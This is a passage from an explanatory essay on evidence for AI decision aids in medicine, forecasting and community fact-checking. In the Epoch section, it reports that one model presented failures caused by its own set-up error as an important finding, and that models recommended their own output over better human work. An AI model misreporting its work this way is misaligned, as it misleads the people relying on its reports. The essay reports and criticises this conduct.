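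All three trials used written cases, in which somebody had already examined the patient and selected the facts. Clinicians in a real clinic have to do both themselves. Penda Health, a company in Nairobi with 16 clinics and more than a thousand patient visits a day, first gave its clinicians an AI adviser that commented on a case only when they asked. According to *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025), Penda wanted a new version that would step in at important moments without producing so many alerts that clinicians stopped reading them. The new tool, AI Consult, checks the notes in the background while the clinician works. It shows a green light if it finds no problem, yellow for a possible concern and red for something the clinician should look at before going on.

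The study covered 39,849 visits at 15 clinics and compared clinicians who had the tool with clinicians who didn't. Those with the tool made 16 per cent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 per cent fewer treatment errors, according to independent doctors who reviewed the records. This is probably the most encouraging result for AI aids in medicine, because the clinicians were doing their ordinary work and stayed in charge. Its two weaknesses are that patients of clinicians with the tool were not clearly more likely to say they felt better, and that OpenAI, whose model the tool uses, ran the study with Penda. The second comparison hardly applies here, because a language model can't physically examine a patient.

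Members of the public did much worse. In *Clinical Knowledge in LLMs Does Not Translate to Human Interactions*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2025) gave 1,298 people in Britain medical scenarios written by doctors. The volunteers had to say what might be wrong and choose what to do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Some used one of three language models, and the others used whatever they normally would, such as a search engine.

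Given the scenarios directly, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9 per cent of cases and chose the right course of action in 56.3 per cent. People using the same models named a relevant condition in less than 34.5 per cent of cases and chose the right course of action in less than 44.2 per cent. They did no better on either measure than people without a model.

### How a good model can fail its user

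The volunteers in the British study often left out symptoms when they described the problem to the model. They also often left a correct condition out of their final answer even though it had appeared in the model's replies.

Losses like these multiply. Suppose a user mentions all the important symptoms 70 per cent of the time, the model then names the right condition 95 per cent of the time, and the user picks it out of the reply 60 per cent of the time. Leaving aside users who would have known the answer anyway, the chance of success is

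0.70 × 0.95 × 0.60 = 0.40.

Improving the model's accuracy from 95 to 99 per cent would raise the result by less than two percentage points. If the model instead asked about missing symptoms, so that users mentioned everything important 90 per cent of the time, the result would rise to 51 per cent. A test that pastes the whole case into the model measures only the model's accuracy, so exam results are a poor guide to how much it will help a patient.

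Doctors know which symptoms to mention, so their difficulties must be partly different. Goh and colleagues suggested that the doctors in their trial wrote poor prompts, stuck to their first idea, or dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, points out that their trial didn't test any of these explanations. *From Tool to Teammate* makes the first two somewhat more plausible, because the system it tested needed no skilful prompting and showed clinicians where it disagreed with them. But the two trials used different doctors and scoring, so the improvement could have other causes.

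Vaccaro and colleagues mention experiments in which people relied too much on AI, and others in which they ignored good suggestions because they disliked automation. A warning that AI makes mistakes may reduce overreliance but lead people to reject more good advice. Users need to know which of an AI's answers to doubt, and that is hard to tell from the answers themselves when wrong ones read as fluently as right ones.

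People could learn when to trust an AI over their own judgment if they found out afterwards who was right. Suppose an official and an AI both predict bed shortages, and the AI is right in three out of four disagreements. The official would learn this within a few weeks and could then overrule the AI only with a good reason. A minister who disagrees with an AI about closing the schools will never get a similar record of who was right. Experiments nearly always use tasks with known answers, so they may overestimate how well people choose between their own view and an AI's on questions without known answers.

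### Current models on open-ended work

Most experiments so far used models that companies have since replaced several times. If today's models could do a whole analysis as well as a good professional, the first comparison would matter less, since the ministry could often do without the official's contribution. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks progress in AI, has tested whether models can do this, using its own work.

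In October 2026, Epoch gave six leading models 11 tasks (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). The tasks included designing graphics, writing short research reports, building interactive data tools, investigating AI data centres and planning research. Each model got about as much background as a new employee would, along with its own workspace and Google account. It had one attempt and no help from people. Epoch marked the results against a list of what it would expect from an employee.

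Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra did best, each meeting 65 per cent of the requirements. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) warn in *We tried to automate Epoch* against reading this as 65 per cent of the way to automation, because the models may have met the easier requirements. Epoch would have rejected or sent back each of these pieces if a person had submitted it.

In one case, GPT-6 Astra ran a small experiment on other AI models but set their output limit so low that 22 per cent of the runs couldn't return an answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models' abilities. An official who received only the polished report would have had trouble noticing that the finding came from a mistake in the set-up. The tested models did better on clearly defined jobs such as coding and data analysis, and Epoch had already dropped one simple chart-making task from the test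 because Fable 5.1 usually got it right first time.

In November, Epoch published results for newer models in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong 2026). None of the six models met the employee standard on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82 per cent and GPT-6.2 Astra 65 per cent, although the two score about the same on Epoch's index of benchmark results. Two Claude models did as well as a contractor at analysing a data centre. On research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas and settle for their first attempt, and they had trouble picking out the most important findings.

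The models also preferred their own output to better work by people. This is a serious defect in an AI aid. If an official asks a model whether to keep the ministry's draft or use the model's version, the model may recommend its own even when the ministry's is better. This preference also makes it harder for a model to improve its work by checking it.

Epoch's results suggest that people can still improve open-ended analysis, for example by noticing that an experiment went wrong or deciding what the reader needs to know. But Epoch tested the models alone, so the results don't show whether people working with them do improve it. The gap may not last, either. If the two rounds are comparable, the score of Anthropic's best model rose from 65 to 82 per cent in about a month.

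### Which features predict a gain

In the 2026 analysis, AI improved people's results by a wide margin when it was better than they were at the task, but not when they were better than the AI. This was mostly true of decisions, since people and AI were more evenly matched at creating things. Buyers of AI aids therefore face an awkward choice, because the users with the most to gain from advice would often do better still by accepting all of it. Experts usually gain less, but they have a better chance of producing something with the AI that neither could have produced alone.

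Dividing the work between the person and the AI helped on both comparisons in the newer studies. The earlier analysis had recommended this after finding only three experiments that assigned the parts in advance. For the minister's staff, it might mean having the AI find every study of school closures and extract the results, while they judge which of the countries studied resemble their own, so that nobody has to choose between two complete answers. The evidence is still fairly weak, because the analysis of the newer studies compared many features at once, and experiments that divided the work may also have differed in other ways.

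The evidence on explanations is less settled. They made no detectable difference in the experiments up to 2023, but in the newer ones, people gained more when the AI explained its answer. This may be because chatbots give better explanations than older systems, which often could only highlight the data that had influenced a prediction. The newer analysis links explanations to larger gains over what people achieve unaided, but doesn't report that they help people working with the AI outperform the AI alone. Explanations could produce that pattern just by persuading people to accept advice that is usually right, in which case they would do harm whenever the advice was wrong.

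Results also depend on the kind of user. People doing small paid tasks online gained less from AI than other participants. They may care less about the answer or know less about the subject, so an experiment with them could underestimate how much a tool would help a ministry's analysts. Penda's clinicians had good reason to care, and Penda also worked to get them to act on the warnings, so an organisation that installs the same software without that effort may not get the same results.

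The tools that did well in medicine offered help without waiting for the user to think of the right question. AI Consult read the notes, and the collaborator in *From Tool to Teammate* set out the disagreement. The doctors and members of the public who had to work out what to type into a blank chat window gained little on diagnosis, though the doctors who used one for treatment decisions did improve. How an interface can also get people to think for themselves is a separate question, as is whether any of these gains come with a loss of skill.

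Funders also need to know how much better a specialised aid is than an ordinary chatbot, because the aid's counterfactual impact depends on that difference. These medical trials don't measure it, since their control groups mostly had reference books, search engines or nothing new. A ministry could do so cheaply for questions such as bed shortages. It would randomly assign staff to the specialised tool or the chatbot, have them write down their own answers before seeing the AI's, and record their initial answers, the AI's answers and their final answers. Comparing these with later hospital records would show whether the tool beat the chatbot and whether staff were right to overrule either one.

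## Whether AI forecasts improve decisions

Forecasting is the AI aid that researchers can test most thoroughly, because they can eventually compare each forecast with what happened. In 2026 tests, the best systems did about as well as the best human forecasters on short-range questions. A forecast helps a minister make a decision only if it is relevant and differs enough from what the minister already believed to affect the choice.

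### How an AI forecasting system works

Suppose the minister's staff ask whether patients with the new virus will fill more than 10,000 hospital beds on 1 March. A typical system first splits this into smaller questions, such as how many beds these patients fill today, how fast admissions are growing and how long they stay. It writes search queries for each, collects news and statistics, and discards whatever is old or irrelevant.

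Next it looks for a base rate. If 12 out of 20 comparable waves reached the equivalent level, it starts at 60 per cent and adjusts for whatever is different this time. The same model can give a different answer on each attempt, so the system makes several estimates, often with several models. If these are 60, 65, 70, 75 and 90 per cent, the median is 70, and the 90 affects it no more than the 75 does.

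The last step is recalibration. If events that the system rated at about 70 per cent have happened 80 per cent of the time, it can report 80 per cent instead. This correction needs a long record, because in 20 such forecasts the difference is only two events, 16 rather than 14, which could easily be luck.

Some AI forecasting systems take more steps than others. The leading entry on ForecastBench, a test that compares AI with human superforecasters, is from the company Cassi AI. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, it generates sub-questions and searches, filters the results, collects forecasts from several models, and has another model study their reasoning before settling on a number. The bots that Metaculus runs for comparison are simpler. They search the news, answer a prompt of about 30 lines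 five times, and combine the answers. The prompt includes instructions to give the time left, the outcome if nothing changes, one scenario in which the event happens and one in which it doesn't, as well as a reminder that the world usually changes slowly.

The best of these simple bots came second out of 96 in Metaculus's tournament in the second quarter of 2025, but in spring 2026 the best came 18th out of 173. After surveying 39 developers from the autumn 2025 tournament, Metaculus concluded that the scaffold around a model makes a much larger difference when everyone uses a leading model. That conclusion counts against the view that better models soon make scaffolds pointless. But the models weren't equal in spring 2026, when the best simple bot ran on GPT-5.1 and most of the top developers who answered a survey were using GPT-5.4.

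### The Brier score

The usual measure of a forecast's accuracy is the Brier score, the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. If the virus fills more than 10,000 beds, a forecast of 70 per cent scores (1 − 0.7)² = 0.09 and a forecast of 90 per cent scores (1 − 0.9)² = 0.01. If it doesn't, they score 0.49 and 0.81, so the bolder forecast does much worse. Answering 50 per cent to everything scores 0.25.

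Forecasters can't expect to improve their Brier score, where lower is better, by exaggerating. Someone who correctly believes the chance is 70 per cent will score 0.21 on average by reporting 70 per cent and 0.25 by reporting 90 per cent.

Small differences in Brier scores can depend on very few events. In *Superforecasters Outscored Polymarket on the 2026 Senate Races* (2026), Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, compared those predictions with prices on the betting site Polymarket for 16 US Senate races. The superforecasters' average score was 0.086 and Polymarket's was 0.101, assuming that the Democrat won a race in Alaska that was still too close to call. About two-fifths of that gap comes from Iowa, where the superforecasters gave the winner a 52 per cent chance and Polymarket gave him 43 per cent. If a few thousand Iowans had voted differently, most of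 the gap would have disappeared.

### Tests on questions with known answers

Waiting for events is slow, so researchers often test AI on past questions. The results look too good if the outcomes leak in through the model's training data or through web pages updated after the event. The choice of questions can also give answers away. If a test set contains only settled questions, and one asks whether an event will happen by 2030, it has probably already happened.

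Even a small amount of leakage can make a system look much better at forecasting than it is. Suppose a system would score 0.15 without leaks, where lower is better, but leaked information lets it score 0.01 on a fifth of the questions. Its average falls to 0.122, an improvement larger than the gap that recently separated a leading model from superforecasters.

A model trained on more recent text can have an unfair advantage in a forecasting test, even if its training data contains none of the outcomes. FutureSearch, which sells AI forecasts, noticed this when testing Claude Opus 5 on questions from spring 2026. The model had more recent training data than most of its competitors, so it had more information about the news of the period and may have searched more effectively. A ministry that compared two products this way could buy the one with the later training date even if it was not the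 better forecaster.

ForecastBench and the Metaculus tournaments avoid most of these problems by using only questions about future events. But companies have often released newer models by the time the answers are known.

### How accurate AI forecasts are now

*Approaching Human-Level Forecasting with Language Models* (Halawi, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) reported a Brier score of 0.179 for a system that searched the news, against 0.149 for the human crowd on forecasting websites (lower is better). *Wisdom of the Silicon Crowd* (Schoenegger and colleagues, 2024) found no clear difference between the median of 12 language models and a crowd of 925 people, but it used only 31 questions. By July 2025, Lu had tested models on 464 Metaculus questions in *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters*. The best models apparently beat the crowd but were still clearly worse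 than expert forecasters.

The expert comparison has since moved quickly. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?*, the best model was GPT-4.5, which scored 0.101 against the superforecasters' 0.081. The institute extended the trend and expected AI to draw level in late 2026. (Scores from different tests aren't comparable, since some sets of questions are easier than others.)

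By July 2026, systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind had probably matched superforecasters. ForecastBench has two kinds of question. "Dataset" questions come from published statistics, such as share prices or counts of armed conflicts, and suit systems that can look up a lot of data. "Market" questions come from prediction platforms and more often concern one-off events. AI had matched superforecasters on dataset questions by May, and in July Cassi AI's system became the first named entry to rank above them on market questions.

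Good Judgment, whose business depends on human forecasters, objects in *Not So Fast* that superforecasters last answered questions for ForecastBench in 2024. The institute extrapolates from those answers to compare superforecasters with today's AI. It accepts that this method becomes less reliable over time, and it planned a new round of human forecasts for autumn 2026.

On its market questions, ForecastBench shows each forecaster the current market price, so a system can score fairly well by copying it. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) found that none of the 527 forecasters on the site had reliably beaten that price, after allowing for the luck that so many attempts would produce. Cassi AI's system and the superforecasters came closest. An AI forecast may therefore add little where a busy market already exists, but few ministerial decisions have such a market.

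Metaculus gives a better comparison because people and AI answer the same questions in the same week. It pays ten professional forecasters with excellent records, the "Pros", and hides their answers from the bots. *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone* (Wilson, 2026) compares the two groups on 99 questions, on subjects ranging from petrol prices to elections. Metaculus picked its team of ten bots by their results on other questions, so that no bot could make the team through luck on these 99. The Pros had three days for each question and could discuss it among themselves, while the bots had an hour and a half.

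The score for each yes-or-no question is 100 × ln(b/p), where b is the probability the bots gave the actual outcome and p is the probability the Pros gave it. Zero is a tie, and a negative score means the Pros did better. The right-hand column of the table shows what each score would mean if the Pros had given the actual outcome a probability of 50 per cent.

| Round | Bot team's average score | Bots' equivalent of the Pros' 50% |
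|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | 45% |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | 46% |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | 42% |
| Q2 2025 | −20.03 | 41% |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | 49.4% |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | 49.9% |

Wilson (2026) published the summer results on 1 December in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*. The gap is far too small to tell from chance. The best individual forecasters are still human, with Pros in the top four places, but bots hold four of the top ten, up from one in spring. Choosing the right bots matters a great deal, because a team of all 274 scored −12.08. Averaging removes errors only if they differ, so adding weak forecasters that make the same mistakes gives those mistakes more weight.

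In August 2026, bots held five of the top ten places in Metaculus's summer cup, an open competition, according to *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville 2026). A year earlier, Robert de Neufville had written that language models couldn't compete with the best people on social and political questions. He now thinks they are close, though he also works with a company that makes one of the systems.

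### People forecasting with an AI assistant

In all these contests, people competed against AI. Schoenegger, Park and colleagues (2024), in *AI-Augmented Predictions*, tested whether AI makes people better forecasters. They gave 991 people a handful of forecasting questions and one of three assistants. The first used GPT-4 Turbo, told to follow the habits of superforecasters. The second used the same model but was told to be overconfident and neglect base rates. The third, given to the control group, used an older, weaker model and gave no numerical predictions.

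People with either of the newer assistants were 24 to 28 per cent more accurate than the control group, and the deliberately poor assistant helped about as much as the good one. One odd question heavily affected these results. Without it, the good assistant improved accuracy by 41 per cent and the poor one by 29 per cent. The researchers made that second comparison after seeing the data, so it is weaker evidence.

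One explanation is that even the poor assistant supplied a lot of knowledge and a definite number to start from, which could help a novice more than good forecasting habits. The result should encourage anyone who fears that a mediocre tool is worse than none. But the experiment compared the poor assistant with a weak model, not with a search engine or a colleague, and nobody knows whether a tool with more harmful errors would also have helped. The headline comparison also didn't show whether people using the AI forecast better than the AI alone, which matters more now that the best systems forecast about as well as superforecasters.

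### When a better forecast is worth having

Suppose that opening extra beds in one district costs £10 million and prevents a loss of £100 million if a surge comes. The expected loss from doing nothing is £100 million times the probability of a surge, so the ministry should open the beds whenever that probability is above 10 per cent.

If a new forecast raises the probability from 12 to 14 per cent, the ministry opens the beds either way, so the improvement is worth nothing. If the new forecast correctly lowers it to 6 per cent, the ministry saves the 10 it would have spent on opening the beds and accepts an expected loss of 6, for an average gain of 4. If the 6 per cent figure is wrong and the chance was really 12 per cent, leaving the beds closed costs the ministry 2 on average.

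The same arithmetic shows why a Brier score is a poor guide to a forecast's value. If the ministry's forecast is 12 per cent for each of 100 such districts, it opens beds in all of them, at a cost of 1,000. A better forecast puts the chance at 6 per cent in half the districts and 18 per cent in the other half. Both forecasts are perfectly calibrated. With the better one, the ministry spends 500 on the riskier half and expects to lose 300 in the rest, so it saves 200 on average.

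The average Brier score improves only from 0.106 to 0.102, a change that most forecasting contests would be too small to detect, but this improvement cuts the ministry's costs by a fifth. If the beds cost 30 per district instead of 10, the ministry would open none under either forecast, and the same improvement in accuracy would save nothing.

AI's main contribution may be the number of forecasts it can make. A program can estimate the risk for 100 districts every morning, which a team of superforecasters could hardly do. Its users still need to know how high a risk must be before they act, and many have never worked that out.

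### Between the forecast and the decision

Whether a forecast improves a decision depends partly on the question chosen. Coefficient Giving's call for proposals gives the example of a candidate whose chance of winning an election rises from 45 to 60 per cent. The election may matter enormously, but the change doesn't help most people decide what to do. A forecast of hurricanes in one region is more useful, because people there can prepare. Vague questions also need to be broken into ones whose answers can be checked. For example, "What will closing the schools do?" can be split into how many teachers will be infected, how many people will be admitted to hospital, and how many nurses will stay at home with their children.

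A minister choosing between two options needs a conditional forecast for each. AI may be weaker at these. Around November 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute found that the models of the time did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones, seemingly from an incomplete grasp of the concept. Experts at the institute told Alexander that they expected gradual improvement and that AI was probably still behind the top superforecasters.

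A correct conditional forecast can still mislead. Governments tend to close schools when an outbreak is already severe. Suppose hospitals overflow in 50 per cent of severe outbreaks when schools are closed and 70 per cent when they are open, and that the figures for mild outbreaks are 5 and 10 per cent. Closing schools reduces the risk in both cases. Suppose also that severe and mild outbreaks are equally common, and that governments close schools in 80 per cent of severe ones and 20 per cent of mild ones. Hospitals then overflow in 41 per cent of outbreaks with schools closed and 22 per cent of those with schools open. A minister who saw only these two conditional forecasts could wrongly conclude that closing schools makes hospitals more likely to overflow.

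The remedy is to ask for separate forecasts for severe and mild outbreaks, and for any other factor that affects both the decision and the result. Ten yes-or-no factors produce 1,024 combinations, which is far too many for a human team but affordable with an AI. Alexander reports that at least one company tries something like this. Nobody has published a study of how well the approach works, and more forecasts won't help if the important factor isn't on the list.

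Officials also want to know the reasons behind a forecast. Coefficient Giving thinks a good record is often not enough to persuade them, and a written explanation lets them spot a mistake, such as a forecast that overlooked the school holidays. Bright Line Watch's *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026) shows one way this could be done. The group, which monitors the health of American democracy, publishes forecasts by experts, the Metaculus community and three AI companies' systems, along with the AI systems' reasoning. Readers can search the reasoning and see which questions have since been settled.

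A plausible explanation for a forecast may have had nothing to do with the number. One check is to change the fact that the explanation relies on and run the forecast again. If a system attributes its 80 per cent chance of a surge to a new variant, but still gives 80 per cent when told that there is no variant, the explanation does not account for the forecast.

The best documented case of a forecast changing a decision involves an older kind of computer model. By July 2020 the United Nations had agreed to release money if a flood model predicted severe flooding along the Jamuna river in Bangladesh. That month the forecast passed the trigger and the UN released $5.2 million, part of which reached families as cash before the water peaked. Pople, Hill and colleagues (2021), in *Anticipatory Cash Transfers in Climate Disaster Response*, found that families who received the cash were 36 per cent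 less likely to go a day without eating during the flood. Officials had agreed on what to predict, the threshold and the response before they saw the forecast, which left less room to dispute it.

AI forecasts of politics or the economy have had no comparable public success. Even for human forecasts, the examples raised in the dispute over funding were mostly modest, such as deciding how many emergency bags a conference venue should keep. There may be confidential successes. It may also be that few organisations have decided in advance what they would do differently if a forecast probability were 20 per cent rather than 5 per cent.

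### Rare events, distant events and forecasts that change the outcome

Scores are of very little use for judging forecasts of rare disasters. If the true chance of a catastrophic epidemic is 1 per cent a year, a forecaster who says 2 per cent overstates the risk by a factor of two, but their expected Brier score is worse by only 0.0001. Fifty years of records would probably contain one such epidemic or none, which is too few to show which forecast is better. Yet a precaution that costs 1.5 and prevents a loss of 100 is worth taking if the chance is 2 per cent and not if it is 1 per cent.

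Forecasts can be accurate on average but biased in high-stakes areas. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) describes an analysis of about a million questions on four forecasting platforms. The crowds' probabilities generally matched how often events happened, but they were systematically biased in some of the areas with the most serious consequences.

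Evidence is similarly scarce for long-range forecasts. ForecastBench asks about periods from a week to ten years, according to Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)*, and its ten-year questions can't have been settled yet. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked 169 superforecasters and specialists to predict long-term threats to humanity. Its *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* could score only 38 short-range questions by mid-2025, and the two groups did about equally well on them. The groups had disagreed sharply about the risk of extinction by 2100, and the scores give no reason to prefer either side.

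Some forecasts also change what they predict. If an AI system warns a health minister that hospitals will run out of beds, and the minister opens more, the shortage never comes and the forecast scores badly. A forecast that a bank will fail can cause the failure. Forethought thinks AI forecasters would have to be very trusted before this became a serious problem. That may be true of forecasts that influence the whole public, but only one minister has to trust the bed forecast, and any forecast good enough to act on will have this problem to some degree. The ministry could instead ask what will happen if it does nothing, but if it then acts, nobody can score the answer.

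### Forecasts of AI itself

People who want AI aids ready before transformative AI need to know how soon it will arrive, but even good forecasters have predicted AI progress badly. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of predictions. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most, AI experts underestimated it less, and the heads of AI companies slightly overestimated it.

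Some forecasts were far off. In December 2024, the median forecast of more than a thousand AI researchers was that AI would solve a famous open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem, in about 2054. AI seems to have solved one in September 2026. Benjamin Todd had put the chance of that happening by the end of 2027 at 7 per cent. According to Alexander, top human and AI forecasters in summer 2026 put the chance of it happening that year at only 5 per cent, at most a few months before the result.

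Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but the companies passed that by July. Superforecasters also underestimated how quickly AI would catch up with them at forecasting. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* discusses a survey, published in February 2026, in which the median superforecaster expected AI to beat superforecasters on ForecastBench by 2028. Several systems had matched them within five months.

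Most of these errors follow from a single mistake about the speed of progress. Todd thinks it was unclear in early 2025 whether the faster pace of the previous year would last, and many people, including Todd, forecast something between that pace and the earlier one. Forecasters did better over shorter periods. Epoch AI found that median predictions for 2025 were close on most benchmarks. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, forecasters expected a top score of 40 per cent and the best model reached 40.7. Their forecast for a test of hacking skills was 20 points too low.

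Assuming that everything will come sooner than forecasters say would not reliably correct these errors. It would have improved forecasts about mathematics and revenue, but most forecasters correctly predicted that AI would have no large effect on employment or economic growth by now.

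## Whether AI helps groups check facts and reach agreement

A forecast that convinces the minister may not convince the teachers' union, or parents who have read something different on their phones. Groups need fact-checking methods that opposing sides will accept, and ways to find terms everyone can live with. The checking tool with the longest public record is Community Notes on X, where volunteers write short corrections to misleading posts and other volunteers rate them. AI now writes about half of the notes that X shows. The largest experiment on helping groups reach agreement tested the Habermas Machine, a Google DeepMind system.

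### How Community Notes chooses a note

Twitter, as X then was, began the programme in January 2021 under the name Birdwatch. At first it recommended a note if 84 per cent of its ratings were "helpful", a rule that organised groups could exploit. Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, describe the model that replaced it, which predicts each rating as a sum of four parts:

rating = general average + rater's leniency + note's helpfulness + (rater's viewpoint × note's viewpoint)

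Ratings run from 0 for "not helpful" to 1 for "helpful". The software infers viewpoints from which raters have tended to agree, without any labels marking them as left-wing or right-wing. It does this by searching for the set of numbers that best reproduces all the past ratings. When one camp likes a note and the other doesn't, the viewpoint term accounts for most of the pattern, which leaves little for the helpfulness term. *Needs More Ratings* (Laprevotte, 2026) reports that X shows a note only if its helpfulness score is at least 0.40 and its viewpoint score is between −0.5 and 0.5. A few other conditions also apply.

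Suppose the general average is 0.3, all raters are equally lenient (so the leniency term is zero), and raters on the left have a viewpoint of −1 and those on the right +1. Two notes appear under a post about school closures. Each gets 100 ratings, 80 from the left and 20 from the right, and 80 of the 100 are "helpful".

One note accuses the government of lying. Everyone on the left likes it and nobody on the right does, so the model has to predict 1 for the left and 0 for the right. A helpfulness of 0.2 and a viewpoint of −0.5 achieve this:

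Left: 0.3 + 0.2 + (−1 × −0.5) = 1

Right: 0.3 + 0.2 + (1 × −0.5) = 0

The other note links to the infection figures, and 80 per cent of each camp likes it. Giving this note a helpfulness of 0.5 and a viewpoint of 0 predicts a rating of 0.8 from everybody. The two notes have the same approval rate, but only the one with the figures has a helpfulness above the 0.40 threshold.

X is also cautious about notes with few ratings. Its software pulls every score towards zero, as if each note had started with about nine ratings that showed no helpfulness. With 100 ratings, the good note's score falls only from 0.5 to 0.46, but the note needs 36 ratings of the same quality before it can appear.

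X shows about one in ten Community Notes, on average 26 hours after the post. Laprevotte reconstructed the main scoring model and found about 530,000 waiting notes that met every condition except the helpfulness score. A third of these would have passed with more ratings like those they already had. Laprevotte proposes showing a note once the evidence for it is stronger than the evidence for several notes that X has already shown. In a replay of past data, this rule would have added about 36,000 notes, which raters judged about as good as the notes that X showed but the rule would have missed.

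Studies have found that a note cuts further reposting by around half once it appears, so the delay matters. About 80 per cent of a post's engagement has typically happened by the time a note appears, so halving the rest prevents only about a tenth of the total.

Meta adopted X's algorithm for Facebook, Instagram and Threads in 2025 and had similar trouble. It published 6 per cent of proposed notes and decided the system was too slow and too easy to manipulate to extend to more countries.

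### What AI note writers have done

AI might help Community Notes by writing more notes sooner. *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* (2025) proposed letting both people and AI write notes, while only people rate them and so decide which ones appear. X admitted its first AI writer on that basis in September 2025. Anyone can build an AI writer, but it has to pass automatic checks on 50 trial notes, and its daily quota then depends on how people rate its notes.

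*AI Writers on Community Notes* (Purnell, 2026), published by the R Street Institute, a think tank, covers the first seven months of AI note-writing on X. Twenty-four AI accounts wrote 31,464 notes, and X showed 18.0 per cent of them, compared with 8.9 per cent of notes by people. The AI notes also needed fewer volunteer ratings, 304 for each note shown compared with 908 for human notes. However, the AI writers may have had better posts to write about. They work from posts that users have already flagged, and they rarely write about the cryptocurrency scams that take up much of the human writers' effort.

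For *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, Li and Bakker (2026) built an AI writer and compared its 1,614 fact-checking notes with 1,332 that people wrote on the same X posts. Raters on the left, in the centre and on the right all preferred the AI notes, although the preference was weaker among raters nearer the extremes, especially on the right. Yet X showed only 13 per cent of the AI notes and 18 per cent of the human ones.

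The reason was mostly timing. When a post had both human and AI notes, the human note usually came first, and early notes collect more ratings. The median human note had 51 ratings and the median AI note had 22. The good note in the example above would score 0.43 and appear if it had 51 ratings, but would score only 0.36 and stay hidden if it had 22. When Li and Bakker recalculated the scores using only people who had rated every note on a post, the AI notes scored slightly higher than the human ones, 0.21 to 0.18.

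AI writers most often go wrong by correcting posts that don't need it. Half of the "not helpful" ratings on AI notes in Purnell's data included the complaint that the note was unnecessary. One note correctly gave the origin of a meme character, but the post was a joke and didn't need correcting.

Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026) report in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* that by June 2026 a single AI writer, the Community Writer, which their own team at SpaceXAI runs, was writing 41 per cent of proposed notes and 52 per cent of those shown, while using 22 per cent of the ratings. It uses relatively few ratings partly because a program checks early ratings every minute and deletes notes that look likely to fail. X showed 86 per cent more notes a day, from all writers, in September 2026 than a year earlier. AI probably accounts for much of the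 increase, but not necessarily all of it, because in late 2025 X also introduced a second scoring model that can pass notes with fewer ratings.

Among posts with a helpful note, 42 per cent had only AI-written notes. Miller and colleagues take this as a sign that people saw the AI note and felt no need to write another. It could also mean that nobody else was interested in the post.

Since February 2026, people and AI have also been able to write notes together. An AI drafts the note, volunteers suggest changes, and the AI revises it. De, Slaughter and colleagues (2026), in *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes*, studied 19,146 versions of such notes and found that the suggestions made them more helpful, especially when a volunteer challenged the draft's main claim. X showed these notes less often than notes by people alone or AI alone, but the comparison isn't fair, because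 joint notes attract few ratings and mostly concern posts that no other writer has written a note on. It therefore doesn't confirm the disappointing result that Vaccaro and colleagues found for people working with AI in general.

### Who is left to rate

The loudest criticism is that a few AI accounts write too many of the notes. Indicator, a publication that covers online deception, calculated that eight AI accounts wrote 50.3 per cent of the notes visible in the first three weeks of May 2026. The programme was supposed to widen the range of voices, but it now relied on a few bots, whose topics and languages depended on how their owners had set them up. Keith Coleman of X replied that the growing number of AI notes on display shows how much people value them.

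Coleman's reply is reasonable about quality, since a slanted note still has to win over raters who usually disagree. But raters can only choose among the notes that exist, so whoever writes half of them has much influence over which posts get corrected. The largest writer now belongs to the company that owns the platform. SpaceXAI has published the Community Writer's code and gives it the same access as outside writers, which makes bias easier to detect.

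A shortage of volunteers would be harder to fix, because the ratings have to come from people and more AI writing can't replace them. Indicator describes research that found requests, contributors, notes and ratings all fell in the three months after X launched its chatbot Grok, which users can ask whether a post is true. The timing doesn't prove that Grok caused the fall, and Purnell found that people still wrote between 54,000 and 70,000 notes a month while AI output grew.

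### Following a claim back to its source

Community Notes shows readers what other people think of a claim, while provenance tracing would show them the evidence behind it. Suppose five newspapers report that closing schools cuts infections by 40 per cent. A tracing tool would find the source each article relies on, check whether it supports the article's claim, and repeat the process for that source until it reached the original data. It might show that all five articles trace back to one press release about one study in one city.

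How much a minister should believe a claim can depend on whether the reports supporting it are independent or copies of one another. If the minister starts at even odds, and a report is twice as likely to appear if the claim is true as if it is false, five independent reports raise the odds to 32 to 1, a 97 per cent probability that the claim is true, while five copies of one report raise them only to 2 to 1, or 67 per cent.

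Oliver Sourbut, commenting on an article by Forethought, argues that most of the practical work of finding out what is true is this kind of checking, because almost everything people know about the wider world reaches them through a long series of retellings. He expects AI to help more by reducing the effort that clerical work takes than through special insight.

Forethought's *AI tools for collective epistemics* describes provenance tracing and four other designs. "Community notes for everything" would put helpful context beside misleading material anywhere on the internet. "Rhetoric highlighting" would mark sentences that are persuasive but misleading, or that misrepresent the work they cite. "Reliability tracking" would show how often someone's past statements on a subject had held up. "Epistemic virtue evals" would test AI systems for bias, sycophancy and manipulation, and an optional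 "pedantic mode" would keep a system from saying anything even ambiguously misleading.

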